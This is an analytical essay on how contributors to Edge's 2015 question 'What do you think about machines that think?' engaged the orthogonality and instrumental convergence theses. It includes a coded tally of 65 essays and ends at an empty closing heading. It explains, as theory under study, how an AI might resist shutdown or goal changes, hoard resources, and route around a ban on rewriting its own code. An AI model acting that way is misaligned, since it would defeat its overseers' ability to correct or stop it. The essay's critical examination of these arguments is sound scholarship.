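# How far the 2015 Edge contributors engaged orthogonality and instrumental convergence

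## The Edge question and the argument behind it

Edge.org is an online magazine where scientists, writers and entrepreneurs discuss ideas for a general audience. Each year its editor, the literary agent John Brockman, asked a large group of contributors one question and published their short essays together. In January 2015 the question was "What do you think about machines that think?"

In 2014, an argument about the dangers of very intelligent machines began to reach the general public. It relies heavily on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a machine could be highly intelligent and still have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The 2015 essays show roughly how far both theses had spread beyond the people who formulated them.

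### The prompt and the contributors

Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) reproduces Brockman's prompt in full. Brockman began with the dangers of AI. He wrote that the old philosophical debates about whether computers can "really" think had led to new conversations about how to deal with AI. He credited the word "superintelligence" to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the phrase "Our Final Hour" to the astronomer Martin Rees. He also quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's recent warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

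He then changed direction and asked whether AIs expect civil rights, whether they have feelings, what kind of government they would choose for us, and whether they and we would include each other in our "circles of empathy". He closed by telling contributors that it was time to grow up, leave aside science fiction and films such as *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*, and answer "this time with rigor".

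Brockman mentioned in his prompt that several eminent people saw a threat, but he did not explain why or set out the argument. Most of his questions also invited thoughts about the inner lives and rights of machines, which the argument does not depend on. A contributor who wrote about consciousness was therefore answering the question Brockman had asked.

He drew contributors from many fields. In *AIをどう見るか* ("How to view AI"), a study for the Japanese policy institute NIRA, Kumon and Hagi (2016) counted 76 natural scientists, 68 scholars in the humanities and social sciences, 23 AI specialists, 14 technology executives or commentators, and 38 others, among them journalists and artists. Some people are counted in two fields, so the figures add up to more than the number of contributors. About one in eight contributors was an AI specialist. The contributors included the originators of the argument: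 Bostrom, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk.

The essays averaged roughly 700 words, based on the total of about 131,500 that Edge gives. Sheizaf Rafaeli, one of the contributors, wrote in a newspaper column that his answer was "ordered to be short", shorter even than the column. The physicist Freeman Dyson used three sentences, which The Marginalian's *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015) quotes in full. In 700 words a contributor can press one objection but can hardly work through a chain of premises. Contributors also could not correct one another, because they did not see the other responses before submitting their own, as Omohundro recalled in *Edge Essay* (2015).

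### The size of the collection

Published figures for the collection range from 182 to 192, mostly because some writers counted responses and others counted people. Gizmodo's launch report, *Edge Asks The Intellects*, gives 182 responses in its opening paragraph and 186 in its closing link, so the lower figure probably reflects an early version of the page. The heading on the later version of Edge's page gives 186 responses, but the list below it has 187 entries. The last entry is Katinka Matson, the artist and Edge co-founder whose picture *Dahlia* illustrates the page. Edge may have left her out of its total, but it doesn't explain the difference.

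Four of the 187 entries are joint. Three have two authors each, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) wrote the fourth. That makes 192 contributors, which matches both Edge's separate contributor directory and Kumon and Hagi's count.

The book came later, on 6 October 2015 according to Kirkus Reviews' *What to Think About Machines That Think*, which notes that few of the essays go beyond five pages. Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry, *What to think about machines that think*, lists 541 pages and some altered titles. For example, Omohundro's online essay "2014-A Turning Point in AI and Robotics" appears there as "Turning point in artificial intelligence".

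### The superintelligence argument

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. People may build a superintelligence, a machine intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.
2. Intelligence does not fix goals. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Most final goals would give such a machine reasons to stay in operation and to gain resources. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it to reach its final goal (the instrumental convergence thesis).
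4. Human values are hard to specify, so the builders may give the machine a final goal that differs from the one they meant.
5. Attempts to confine, correct or switch off the machine may fail.

If all five hold, a superintelligence could come into conflict with human beings even though nobody intended it to.

Orthogonality alone shows only that a superintelligence with an alien goal is possible. Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will* that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a machine some chosen goal might be hard in practice. The fourth premise has to show that an alien goal is likely. Bostrom thought it "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that cares about human welfare. Omohundro (2016) was less pessimistic, writing in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that he had seen no evidence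 that aligning a machine's goals with human values is extremely hard, though he added that simple proposals tend to bring back the same bad behaviour in a more complicated form.

The fifth premise responds to the suggestion that people could switch the machine off or confine it. In a March 2008 conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), Omohundro considered a system whose designers bar it from rewriting its own code. He argued that if rewriting the code would serve its goal, the system would treat the restriction as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second system to run the improved code.

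Many versions of the argument add an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and capability rises rapidly beyond the human level, leaving people less time to react. The five premises do not require it, because a superintelligence that arrived slowly could still have the wrong goal.

### Orthogonality in Bostrom's wording

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that, in principle, an agent of nearly any intelligence could have nearly any final goal. He gives deliberately silly examples, such as a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to fill the future with paperclips.

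Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He chose this narrow sense because some philosophers take "rationality" to include good judgement about ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and for Bostrom that makes him intelligent.

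Bostrom handles moral truth in the same way. Even if objective moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasps them is moved to act on them, a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire also supports the thesis, but Bostrom gives several ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

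His caveats are modest. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A system can be said to have a goal only if the goal connects with its decision-making. And a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. None of these caveats implies that a machine will become kinder as it becomes more intelligent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) draws the usual conclusion that a highly intelligent machine would not realise that making paperclips is pointless and take up art or human happiness instead.

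### Instrumental convergence, from Omohundro to Bostrom

The second thesis goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008), a paper for the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence. Omohundro's running example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he derived them step by step.

A system with a goal does better if it improves itself, since each improvement helps it for the rest of its existence. But self-modification is risky, because a careless change could alter the goal. The system therefore has reason to state its goal precisely, as a utility function that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. In the talk, Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis,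 and who drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off.

The more worrying drives follow from this. The robot would protect its utility function. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's own site, the chess robot resists an attempt to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It would also resist being switched off, since it could then play no chess, and it would seek space, time, matter and free energy, which are useful for almost any goal.

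Bostrom credited Omohundro with pioneering the idea and kept its core, but he disliked the word "drive", which suggests a felt urge. He pointed out that people do not normally have a drive to file their tax returns, although many have good instrumental reasons to do so. In his version, some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them makes an agent more likely to reach its goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition.

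Bostrom qualified nearly all of them. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise that others can trust. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easily obtained technology or competes with equally powerful rivals. Bostrom also conceded that the strategic considerations among several superintelligences were not yet well understood. But he argued that even a machine with a limited goal could seek resources indefinitely. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check its count repeatedly, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about.

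The strength of the instrumental convergence thesis is still disputed, and Bostrom's own wording leaves room for disagreement. He informally describes goals that "almost any" intelligent agent would be likely to pursue, but changes this to "many" in the formal statement. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis, and that neither the leading informal defence nor later mathematical theorems establish one. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tests both the instrumental convergence and orthogonality theses against several objections, including moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. An Edge contributor could therefore have had substantive grounds for doubting either thesis.

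### What neither thesis claims

Neither thesis involves malice. In the familiar revolt story, machines turn on their makers out of hatred, ambition or a sudden awakening. In Bostrom's account, by contrast, a machine that calculates pi might destroy humanity because it expected to calculate more digits that way, and it might cooperate for as long as that produced more digits.

The argument does not depend on consciousness either. Bostrom defines intelligence by what a system can work out and achieve, and he allows for systems so alien that they contain nothing resembling human beliefs or desires. He opens his paper by warning against reading human motives into machines. He uses Yudkowsky's example of pulp-magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, which assume that an alien would find her attractive. He adds that a machine need not value its own survival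 for its own sake.

Critics had long told Omohundro that he was anthropomorphising, or that his reasoning held only for evolved creatures. He meant it to cover anything that tries to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria. His phrasing could add to the confusion, as when he told the 2008 audience that the chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He was describing how the robot would act, but a listener could easily take this as a claim about its character.

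### What contributors could have read by the end of 2014

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* had been online since November 2007, some months before the conference volume appeared. Bostrom's paper appeared in *Minds and Machines* in May 2012. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, made the case at length, and Brockman's prompt to the contributors used the word "superintelligence". In November 2014 Hibbard (2014) released a book on harmful and unintended AI behaviour, with a chapter on unintended instrumental actions, written so that readers could skip the mathematics. Sceptics could turn to "The Myth of AI", a recent Edge conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that Brockman recommended in the prompt.

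The specialist literature was still small. In his Edge answer, Bostrom called research on controlling a superintelligence a "tiny but burgeoning" field. But contributors could learn the instrumental convergence thesis without reading much of it, because the transcript of Omohundro's ten-minute talk had been on his website since February 2009.

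## How many essays addressed which premise

Kumon and Hagi classified every contributor's answer by how hopeful or worried the contributor was. Counting by premise requires a different rule, and the one below covers 65 essays.

### What the NIRA classification measured

Members of Kumon and Hagi's team divided the 192 contributors between them, read each essay and coded it on four axes. They then settled the codes over several meetings, without checking the results with the contributors. The percentages are out of 219 entries because some contributors are counted twice.

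| Axis | Share of the 219 entries |
|---|---|
| Kind of AI imagined | weak 26%, human-level 37%, superintelligent 15%, other 23% |
| Will it come about? | yes 56%, neutral 16%, no 17%, other 11% |
| Outlook for society | optimistic 35%, neutral 24%, pessimistic 13% |
| What to do | promote it 34%, be cautious 31% |

"Weak" AI here means a system that is good at particular jobs, such as calculation or classification. In the last two rows, the remaining entries fell under other headings, including outright resistance to AI.

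Contributors who pictured a more powerful machine tended to be more cautious. Of the entries about superintelligent AI, 44% recommended caution, and the most common outlook was neutral, at 38%. Of those about weak AI, 42% were optimistic. But when Kumon and Hagi ran a principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the dimensions along which answers differ most, outlook and recommended response mattered most. The kind of AI was not important, though they had expected it to be.

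The 15% is not the share of contributors who took up the superintelligence argument. Kumon and Hagi define superintelligent AI as AI that surpasses human beings and may even have free will, which the argument does not require. They also put Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, among those who imagined weak AI, although he addressed the argument by quoting and disputing the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction of an intelligence explosion.

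The figure of 56% who expected AI to arrive is no easier to interpret. A contributor who expected better medical monitoring and one who expected a superintelligence both count as a yes, since each was predicting the kind of AI he had in mind. Where a contributor had not mentioned one of the axes, the team inferred his position from the rest of the essay. This may be a fair way to estimate his attitude, but it can't show whether he had considered a premise.

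The weakness is clearest in a group of 16 entries coded as discussing human-level AI, judging it feasible, being optimistic and supporting development. Omohundro and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker are both in this group because their essays end hopefully, and Kumon and Hagi chose Omohundro to represent it. But Omohundro warns that most systems would resist being turned off and would gather resources unless designers build in human values, while Pinker calls fears of computers running amok a waste of emotional energy.

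Kumon and Hagi's summaries also leave out the passages most relevant to the two theses. Their summary of Omohundro does not mention the drives, and their summary of Pinker omits his remark that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". A reader of the classification would therefore not know that Omohundro stated the instrumental convergence thesis or that Pinker stated the core of the orthogonality thesis.

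The same thing happens in a group of eight entries about human-level AI that treat it as feasible, are neutral in outlook and urge caution. In this group, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell feared that capable machines might not share human values, while the psychologist Richard Nisbett worried that people would lose their motivation if machines did every job better.

### MIRI's selection of 32 essays

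*Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* is a smaller selection that comes closer to the argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it on its blog on 1 November 2015, according to MIRI's archive page for that day. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, reposted it and named Rob Bensinger as the author.

Bensinger listed the 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers that he called argumentative, with a passage from each. He said that MIRI was especially interested in the views of computer professionals, but that they were not uniquely qualified to make predictions about AI. He thought psychology, neuroscience, economics and several other disciplines were also relevant.

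Bensinger's list is useful for a count because he chose contributors by profession, not for agreeing with MIRI. Computing professionals are also likely to have encountered the argument more often than contributors from fields such as archaeology.

Bensinger's list also has two biases. He said that he had concentrated on passages about the motives of AI systems and the outcomes they might bring, and that no excerpt was meant to sum up its essay, so the excerpts will contain more about goals than the essays do on average. The other bias comes from MIRI's connections. Four of the 32 contributors on the list are tied to MIRI, three as advisers (Omohundro, Russell and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn) and one as a researcher (Yudkowsky).

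### The counting rule

The count first separates essays that discuss risk from those that do not. Risk here means any harm that AI might do to people, from lost privacy to extinction, and a passing mention is not enough to qualify. Essays that do not discuss risk are not counted as misunderstanding the argument.

Each of the other essays gets a yes or a no on four questions.

1. Goals: does the contributor say whether intelligence brings particular goals with it? Any answer counts, including the answer that intelligent machines will naturally be kind.
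2. Means: does the contributor consider that a machine without human drives might still seek resources or power, or resist being switched off, as a means to something else?
3. Another premise: does the contributor address how capable machines could become and how soon, whether their builders could give them the right goals, or whether people could control them?
4. Revolt story: does the contributor reply to the idea that machines will turn on people or take over out of malice, ambition or a sudden awakening?

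"Caricature only" means that the contributor replied to the revolt story but to none of the other three. The label is not a judgement of the essay's quality, and some of these essays make good points about other topics.

The counts follow rules set in advance. An essay that affirms or denies a thesis counts as addressing it, even if it does not name the thesis or mention Bostrom. A joint essay counts once. A contributor who says only that machines cannot be conscious or have feelings has not addressed their capability. For instrumental convergence, a bare statement that machines will not care about survival does not count, because the thesis does not require them to care about it. A claim that a machine will want power because it is ambitious, as people are, does not count either.

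### The essays in the count

The count covers 65 essays, 32 from Bensinger's list and 33 more from Edge's page of full texts. The 33 come from the 40 entries on that page from the scholar Noga Arikha to the cognitive biologist Tecumseh Fitch, excluding Matson's picture and six essays already on Bensinger's list. They are mostly by psychologists, physicists, writers and artists. The marks are based on full texts for 39 of the 65 essays and on Bensinger's excerpts for the other 26. Fitch's essay, counted among the 39, lacks its closing lines.

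Six essays appear both as excerpts and in full, which allows a test of how reliable the excerpts are. Reading the full essay adds a "yes" for four of the six and removes none.

- Omohundro's excerpt contains his drives but not his statement that a rational system's goals are "completely separable" from its reasoning. On the excerpt alone he would get no mark for goals.
- The computer scientist Daniel Hillis opens by saying that it is in the nature of intelligence to grow. His mark for goals depends on that sentence, which comes before the excerpt begins.
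- The three founders of DeepMind complain in the excerpt about Hollywood's picture of AI. In the full essay they also deny that human-level AI is just around the corner. The excerpt alone would have put them under "caricature only".
- Thomas Dietterich, another computer scientist, rejects the idea that connected algorithms will "spontaneously take over the universe", but this too comes before his excerpt.

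The marks for the security expert Bruce Schneier and the software artist Scott Draves do not change.

A yes based on an excerpt is therefore fairly safe, but a no means only that the passage Bensinger chose does not settle the matter, and some of these noes are probably wrong. For example, the excerpt from the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan discusses whether an AI could suffer, so he counts as not discussing risk. But Kumon and Hagi report him as warning that once sophisticated AI has appeared, it will be too late to discuss what it may bring.

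One reader gave all the marks, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree. Anyone can check a mark against the essay, though. A yes for one essay doesn't depend on what the others contain, so if ten of the 65 contributors addressed the goals question, at least ten in the whole collection did.

The count gives only minimums like these and can't support an estimate for the whole collection, because neither part of it is a random sample. One part consists of entries by computing professionals, and the other takes entries in the order they appear on a web page. The count also leaves out 122 of the 187 entries, including those by Bostrom, Martin Rees and the physicist Max Tegmark.

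### The tally

A dagger marks an essay for which the evidence is Bensinger's excerpt. The first four rows overlap, because one contributor can earn several marks.

| | Bensinger's list | Further essays | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 8 of 32: Bach†, Helbing†, Hillis, Omohundro, Russell†, Schneier, Wissner-Gross†, Yudkowsky† | 2 of 33: Jeffery, Pinker | 10 of 65 |
| Means | 2 of 32: Omohundro, Wissner-Gross† | 3 of 33: C. Anderson, Lisi, Tracy and Laurin | 5 of 65 |
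| Another premise | 17 of 32: Bach†, Bongard†, Brooks†, Dietterich, Gershenfeld†, Hassabis and colleagues, Helbing†, Hillis, Krause†, Norvig†, Omohundro, Poggio†, Russell†, Schank†, Schneier, Tallinn†, Yudkowsky† | 12 of 33: Aguirre, C. Anderson, Croak, Golomb, Jeffery, Lisi, Naughton, Paul, Pinker, Sasselov, Spiropulu, Vassar | 29 of 65 |
| Revolt story | 6 of 32: Brooks†, Dietterich, Hassabis and colleagues, Kosko†, Krause†, Schank† | 9 of 33: Croak, Fitch, Lieberman, Lisi, Norton, Paul, Pinker, Spiropulu, Sutherland | 15 of 65 |
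| Caricature only | 1 of 32: Kosko† | 4 of 33: Fitch, Lieberman, Norton, Sutherland | 5 of 65 |
| Risk, but none of the four marks | 5 of 32: R. Anderson†, Draves, Kleinberg and Mullainathan†, Pentland†, Rafaeli† | 4 of 33: Bousso, MacKinnon, Markoff, Obrist | 9 of 65 |
| No discussion of risk | 8 of 32: Christian†, Gelernter†, Hearst†, Lloyd†, Martin†, O'Reilly†, Sejnowski†, Shanahan† | 12 of 33: Arikha, Chabris, F. Dyson, Gruber and Saucedo, Hoffman, Parker, Popova, Ridley, Ritchie, Salcedo-Albaran, Shafir, Taylor | 20 of 65 |

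Thirteen of the 65 essays address orthogonality or instrumental convergence. Only Omohundro and the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross address both. A fairer comparison is with the 45 essays that discuss risk, of which the 13 make up a little under a third.

Capability received far more attention than either thesis. Of the 29 essays marked for another premise, some for more than one, 23 concern how capable machines could become or how soon. The six that don't are by Bongard, Helbing, Jeffery, Russell, Schneier and Yudkowsky. Nine of the 29 concern the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals: Aguirre, Bongard, Hillis, Jeffery, Omohundro, Russell, Schneier, Vassar and Yudkowsky. Six concern control: Dietterich, Helbing, Jeffery, Omohundro, Pinker and Vassar.

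This imbalance is unsurprising given the question. People who are asked about machines that think will naturally start with whether such machines will exist, and many contributors had a professional view on that. Contributors who expected no such machines for a century also had little reason to ask what goals the machines would have.

Few contributors replied only to the revolt story. Fifteen of the 65 replied to it, but ten of these also addressed a premise of the argument. Pinker, for example, mocks the idea of robots with an "alpha-male psychology", but most of his case consists of other arguments. He separates intelligence from goals, doubts that progress will be fast and argues that engineers will build in safeguards.

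Means is the rarest of the four marks, and even its count of five may overstate support for the thesis. One of the five is Omohundro, who was restating his own work. The theoretical physicist Garrett Lisi and the psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin expect machines to seek resources because they will have to compete for them. Omohundro's and Bostrom's version does not require competition. If the mark were limited to that version, probably only Omohundro would qualify.

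The two halves of the table differ most on goals, which eight of the 32 essays on Bensinger's list addressed, compared with two of the 33 further essays. This may be because computing professionals had thought about the question more, but Bensinger was also looking for passages about motives, and three of his eight essays are by the MIRI associates Omohundro, Russell and Yudkowsky. Without the four MIRI associates on his list, the count is five of 28. That is still a higher share than two of 33, but the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

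### Borderline cases

Several marks could reasonably go the other way.

The case for counting Hillis and the neuroscientist Kate Jeffery as addressing goals is weak. Hillis says that intelligence by its nature expands, which is perhaps more a remark about growth than about goals. Jeffery suggests only in passing that very intelligent and creative machines might begin to imagine being free.

Four other contributors come close to addressing the premise about goals but are counted as a no. The roboticist Josh Bongard compares machines with three different assigned goals, but does not say whether intelligence would bring goals of its own. Roger Schank, an AI researcher, says that computers lack human needs. Beatrice Golomb, a professor of medicine, writes of a "supremacy imperative" that people could attach to a superintelligence, which seems to imply that it would not come with one. The physicist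 Anthony Aguirre expects an early general AI to be effective but "insane", though he describes instability more than a goal. Depending on how one treats these six borderline cases, the total is between 8 and 14.

The total for means is less certain. Wissner-Gross argues that intelligent machines will try to make themselves freer, and Chris Anderson, the curator of the TED conferences, argues that intelligence gains power from every added connection and resource. Both conclude that machines would therefore treat people well. Both count as a yes because they reason about what such a machine would find useful, but one could read freedom as the final goal of Wissner-Gross's machines rather than a means.

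Pinker's essay does not count as addressing instrumental convergence, though it is the hardest case to classify. He describes an AI so good at one programmed goal, "like commandeering energy", that it overrides human safety. This AI has no human drives and seeks a resource, but energy is its goal, not a means to another one. When he asks why a system would disable its safeguards, he considers only a wish to dominate.

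Four other contributors come close on means.

- Schneier says that a threat of execution would have no effect on a machine unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself.
- Dietterich mentions a "devious" system that talks people into giving it resources, but he discusses how to withhold them and does not ask why it would want them.
- Hillis expects machines to be hungry for power, but "like us".
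- Yudkowsky's excerpt includes a universe of paperclips, which he uses to make a point about preferences.

Counting Pinker and these four would raise the total from five to ten, and removing Wissner-Gross and Anderson would lower it to three.

The "caricature only" category is small on any reading, but its size is uncertain because only two of the five cases are clear. The psychologist Matthew Lieberman dismisses a robot apocalypse and moves on to what thinking feels like. Michael Norton of Harvard Business School mentions the fear that computers will revolt, then says he worries instead that they will not be buggy enough to be creative.

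The other three are arguable. Rory Sutherland, an advertising executive, leaves "intentionally evil cyborgs" to Hollywood because he fears unintended consequences more. This resembles the superintelligence argument, but he applies it to technology in general. Fitch denies that silicon chips can give meaning to what they compute, and Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer, says that algorithms will not "wake up" because they consist of additions and multiplications. Both claims could be read as doubts about capability.

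Four essays could move the other way. The software pioneer Kai Krause and the artist James Croak both reject the idea of a takeover, but they mix doubts about capability with doubts about consciousness and creativity. Draves replies to fears of a "conflict between human and computer", but his examples are lost jobs and military drones. Arikha mentions robots that might attack us, but only as something imagined in science fiction. Depending on which essays move, the class could contain as few as two essays or as many as nine.

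Tallinn and the astronomer Dimitar Sasselov, like Krause and Croak, are doubtful inclusions under "another premise". Tallinn says that AI might develop further technologies on its own, and Sasselov says that slow development would make pitfalls easy to avoid, but neither develops the point much.

Among the excluded essays, the one by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan mentions "all-powerful machine intelligence" as a later worry and then turns to automated decisions. The journalist John Markoff sees no sign of machines that think as people do, but his subject is people's growing dependence on software. Rebecca MacKinnon, who studies rights on the internet, asks whether networks could require human approval for some actions. The physicist Raphael Bousso argues on statistical grounds that thinking machines are unlikely to replace humanity with a much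 longer-lived civilisation, which disputes the conclusion rather than a premise. Adding these four essays and those by Kosko and Fitch would raise the total from 29 to 35, while removing only the four doubtful inclusions would lower it to 25.

The class of essays that don't discuss risk depends on the rule's first step. Freeman Dyson and the philosopher Eduardo Salcedo-Albaran doubt that thinking machines or a flawless superintelligence are possible, but neither connects this doubt with danger. The writer Maria Popova says that a conscious machine's ideals "will not be our ideals", which is close to orthogonality, but she is writing about imagination and morality. Moshe Hoffman, a research scientist at Harvard, satirizes how people assign rights by having AIs demand a right not to be taken offline. Without that first step, all four essays would have earned at least one mark.

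## Whether intelligence brings its own goals

In the ten essays counted under goals, Bach, Omohundro, Pinker, Russell, Schneier and Yudkowsky treat intelligence and goals as separate. Helbing, Hillis, Jeffery and Wissner-Gross suggest, some only in passing, that intelligent machines would develop certain goals. Several contributors outside the count also discuss the question. Those who expect machines to be kind mostly argue that kindness would be advantageous, or that people would breed or raise machines to be kind. Neither argument contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

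### Yudkowsky's argument from Hume

Yudkowsky (2015) gives the fullest argument for the orthogonality thesis in *The Value Loading Problem*, where he answers the question of why a superintelligence can't work out its own goals.

In 1739 David Hume observed that philosophers would describe how the world is and then suddenly start writing about what "ought" to be. Yudkowsky restates this gap as a difference between an agent's probability distribution, which holds its beliefs about the world, and its utility function, which holds its preferences. The preferences contain information that the beliefs do not supply.

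1. Imagine two futures a hundred million years from now. In one, a civilisation of many strange and mostly happy intelligences spans the galaxies. In the other, most of the available matter has become paperclips.
2. Take a mind that prefers the civilisation. One can trace this preference back to the point where it entered the system.
3. Now imagine a mind with a different algorithm at that point, which ranks the paperclips higher.
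4. Someone may object that any intelligent mind would be aghast at the folly of pursuing paperclips. But being aghast also depends on a preference, so one can trace that back too and describe a slightly different mind that lacks it.

The swap need not make the mind less capable. Suppose plan A leads to the civilisation with probability 0.9 and to paperclips with probability 0.1, while plan B has the opposite odds. A mind that gives the civilisation a utility of 1 and the paperclips 0 expects a utility of 0.9 from plan A and 0.1 from plan B, so it chooses A. If the two utilities are swapped, it chooses B. Its predictions and its skill in acting on them are the same in both cases.

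This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that enough factual knowledge would lead a machine to good goals. It is less effective against a philosopher who holds that some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, motivate anyone who fully understands them. Yudkowsky assumes that beliefs and preferences separate cleanly, which that philosopher denies. Bostrom avoids this assumption by arguing that a machine could plan superbly and still lack the faculty for grasping moral truths.

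Yudkowsky's argument also covers only minds that we can describe, and some of those may be impossible to build. Stuart Armstrong tried to close this gap in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), which defends a narrower version of the thesis than Bostrom's. He first argued that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as physically possible machines and as idealised ones such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would need unlimited computing power. He then argued that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with a very wide range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. Armstrong concluded that a machine's high intelligence is no reason to presume it is moral. His argument does not show which goals builders are likely to give such a machine.

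Yudkowsky imagines a machine that learns values from examples of happy, smiling people. At first it makes people smile, and its builders think the method works. Once it is intelligent enough, it invents molecular nanotechnology and covers the universe with tiny smiley faces. The machine is pursuing the goal its builders programmed, not the one they wanted, and its greater intelligence does not correct the mistake.

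Yudkowsky adds that he is not worried about AIs "spontaneously developing emotional resentment for humans". Bensinger's excerpt omits this sentence, so Yudkowsky is not counted as replying to the revolt story, although he should be. In comments on the Edge essays that December, Häggström (2015) described Tegmark's views as fairly close to Yudkowsky's.

### Goals supplied from outside

In the passage that MIRI reprinted, Russell complains that AI has followed operations research, statistics and economics in treating the utility function as "exogenously specified", meaning set from outside the system. When a machine does something terrible, researchers can then say its decisions were excellent and only the utility function was wrong. Russell replies that if he behaved as the machine did, people would say it was his fault.

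He therefore accepts that a machine can be very good at pursuing a bad goal, but he objects to researchers in the field treating this as success. He writes that even if a machine invented incredible technologies to turn the reachable universe into paperclips, its decisions would still be "just plain dumb". As a remedy, he proposes research on value alignment, which means making a machine's goals agree with human values.

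One method Russell suggests is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches how someone behaves and infers what that person is trying to achieve. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. Russell stresses that the robot learns what people value so that it can help them get it, and does not come to want coffee itself. But a machine could also use what it learns to manipulate its owner, so the designers would still have to give it the aim of serving human values. Russell's remedy therefore fits the orthogonality thesis well.

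The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach states the core of the orthogonality thesis almost as directly as Bostrom does. In *The Age Of The New Machines*, Bach (2015) calls intelligence "a toolbox to reach a given goal" and says that it does not by itself entail motives. He argues that human desires for self-preservation and power come from primate evolution, not from human intelligence. He expects an AI's motives to be, "at least initially", those of the companies, governments and individuals that use it. AI could make a company with a harmful business model truly dangerous, or help an organisation that wants to improve people's lives do so more efficiently.

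Bach and Yudkowsky agree about orthogonality but draw different lessons from it. Bach thinks every society will get the AI it deserves, so making AI benevolent is closely connected with reforming institutions. Yudkowsky thinks it will make little difference whether nice or nasty people build the first advanced AI if even the nice ones don't know how to make it nice. Bach's conclusion holds only if people can accurately pass their motives on to a machine, and the smiley-face example is meant to show how they might fail. Bach's "at least initially" leaves room for this problem, but he does not pursue it.

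Others have used the same separation of goals from intelligence to reassure readers. Alun Anderson (2015), a former editor of *New Scientist*, starts *AI Will Make Us Smart And Robots Afraid* with the ruthless geniuses of James Bond films. He explains that human brains grew partly because life in larger groups rewarded manipulation and deceit. But he argues that thinking doesn't always involve a need to compete and win, and that people can build intelligence "without that intelligence having any needs or desires at all", such as climate models and the software that recommends books. Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, also sees no reason for machines to become self-interested as they become more intelligent. Pinker combines the same separation with optimism.

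Anderson is right that intelligence need not bring human vices, but by the same reasoning it may not bring concern for people. A climate model estimates the state of the planet decades ahead but has no goal, whereas the superintelligence argument concerns a system that uses its predictions to reach one. Such a system could do harm without any of a Bond villain's vices.

Donald Hoffman (2015), a cognitive scientist, reaches a similar view from biology in *Evolving AI*. He says that AIs might think, feel and moralise in almost any way people can imagine, and in many ways they can't. He treats the variety of intelligences that evolution has produced as a minimum for what is possible. For example, a hungry female of one mantis species releases a pheromone that attracts males, and then eats them, and an older blue-footed booby chick may peck its younger sibling to death while their mother looks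 on. Hoffman also expects no upper limit on this variety, because in evolutionary game theory as few as four competing strategies can produce chaotic dynamics.

Hoffman's examples support the orthogonality thesis less strongly than Yudkowsky's argument does, because a mantis is not highly intelligent. They show that effective behaviour can serve ends that people find appalling, but not that a much more intelligent creature could have the same ends. Hoffman is not alarmed. He recommends prudence, as with rattlesnakes and grizzly bears, and would bet "long odds" against AI causing human extinction. But people can take precautions against rattlesnakes because they understand the snakes far better than the snakes understand them, and a superintelligence might understand people better than they understand it.

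### Machines that learn to cooperate

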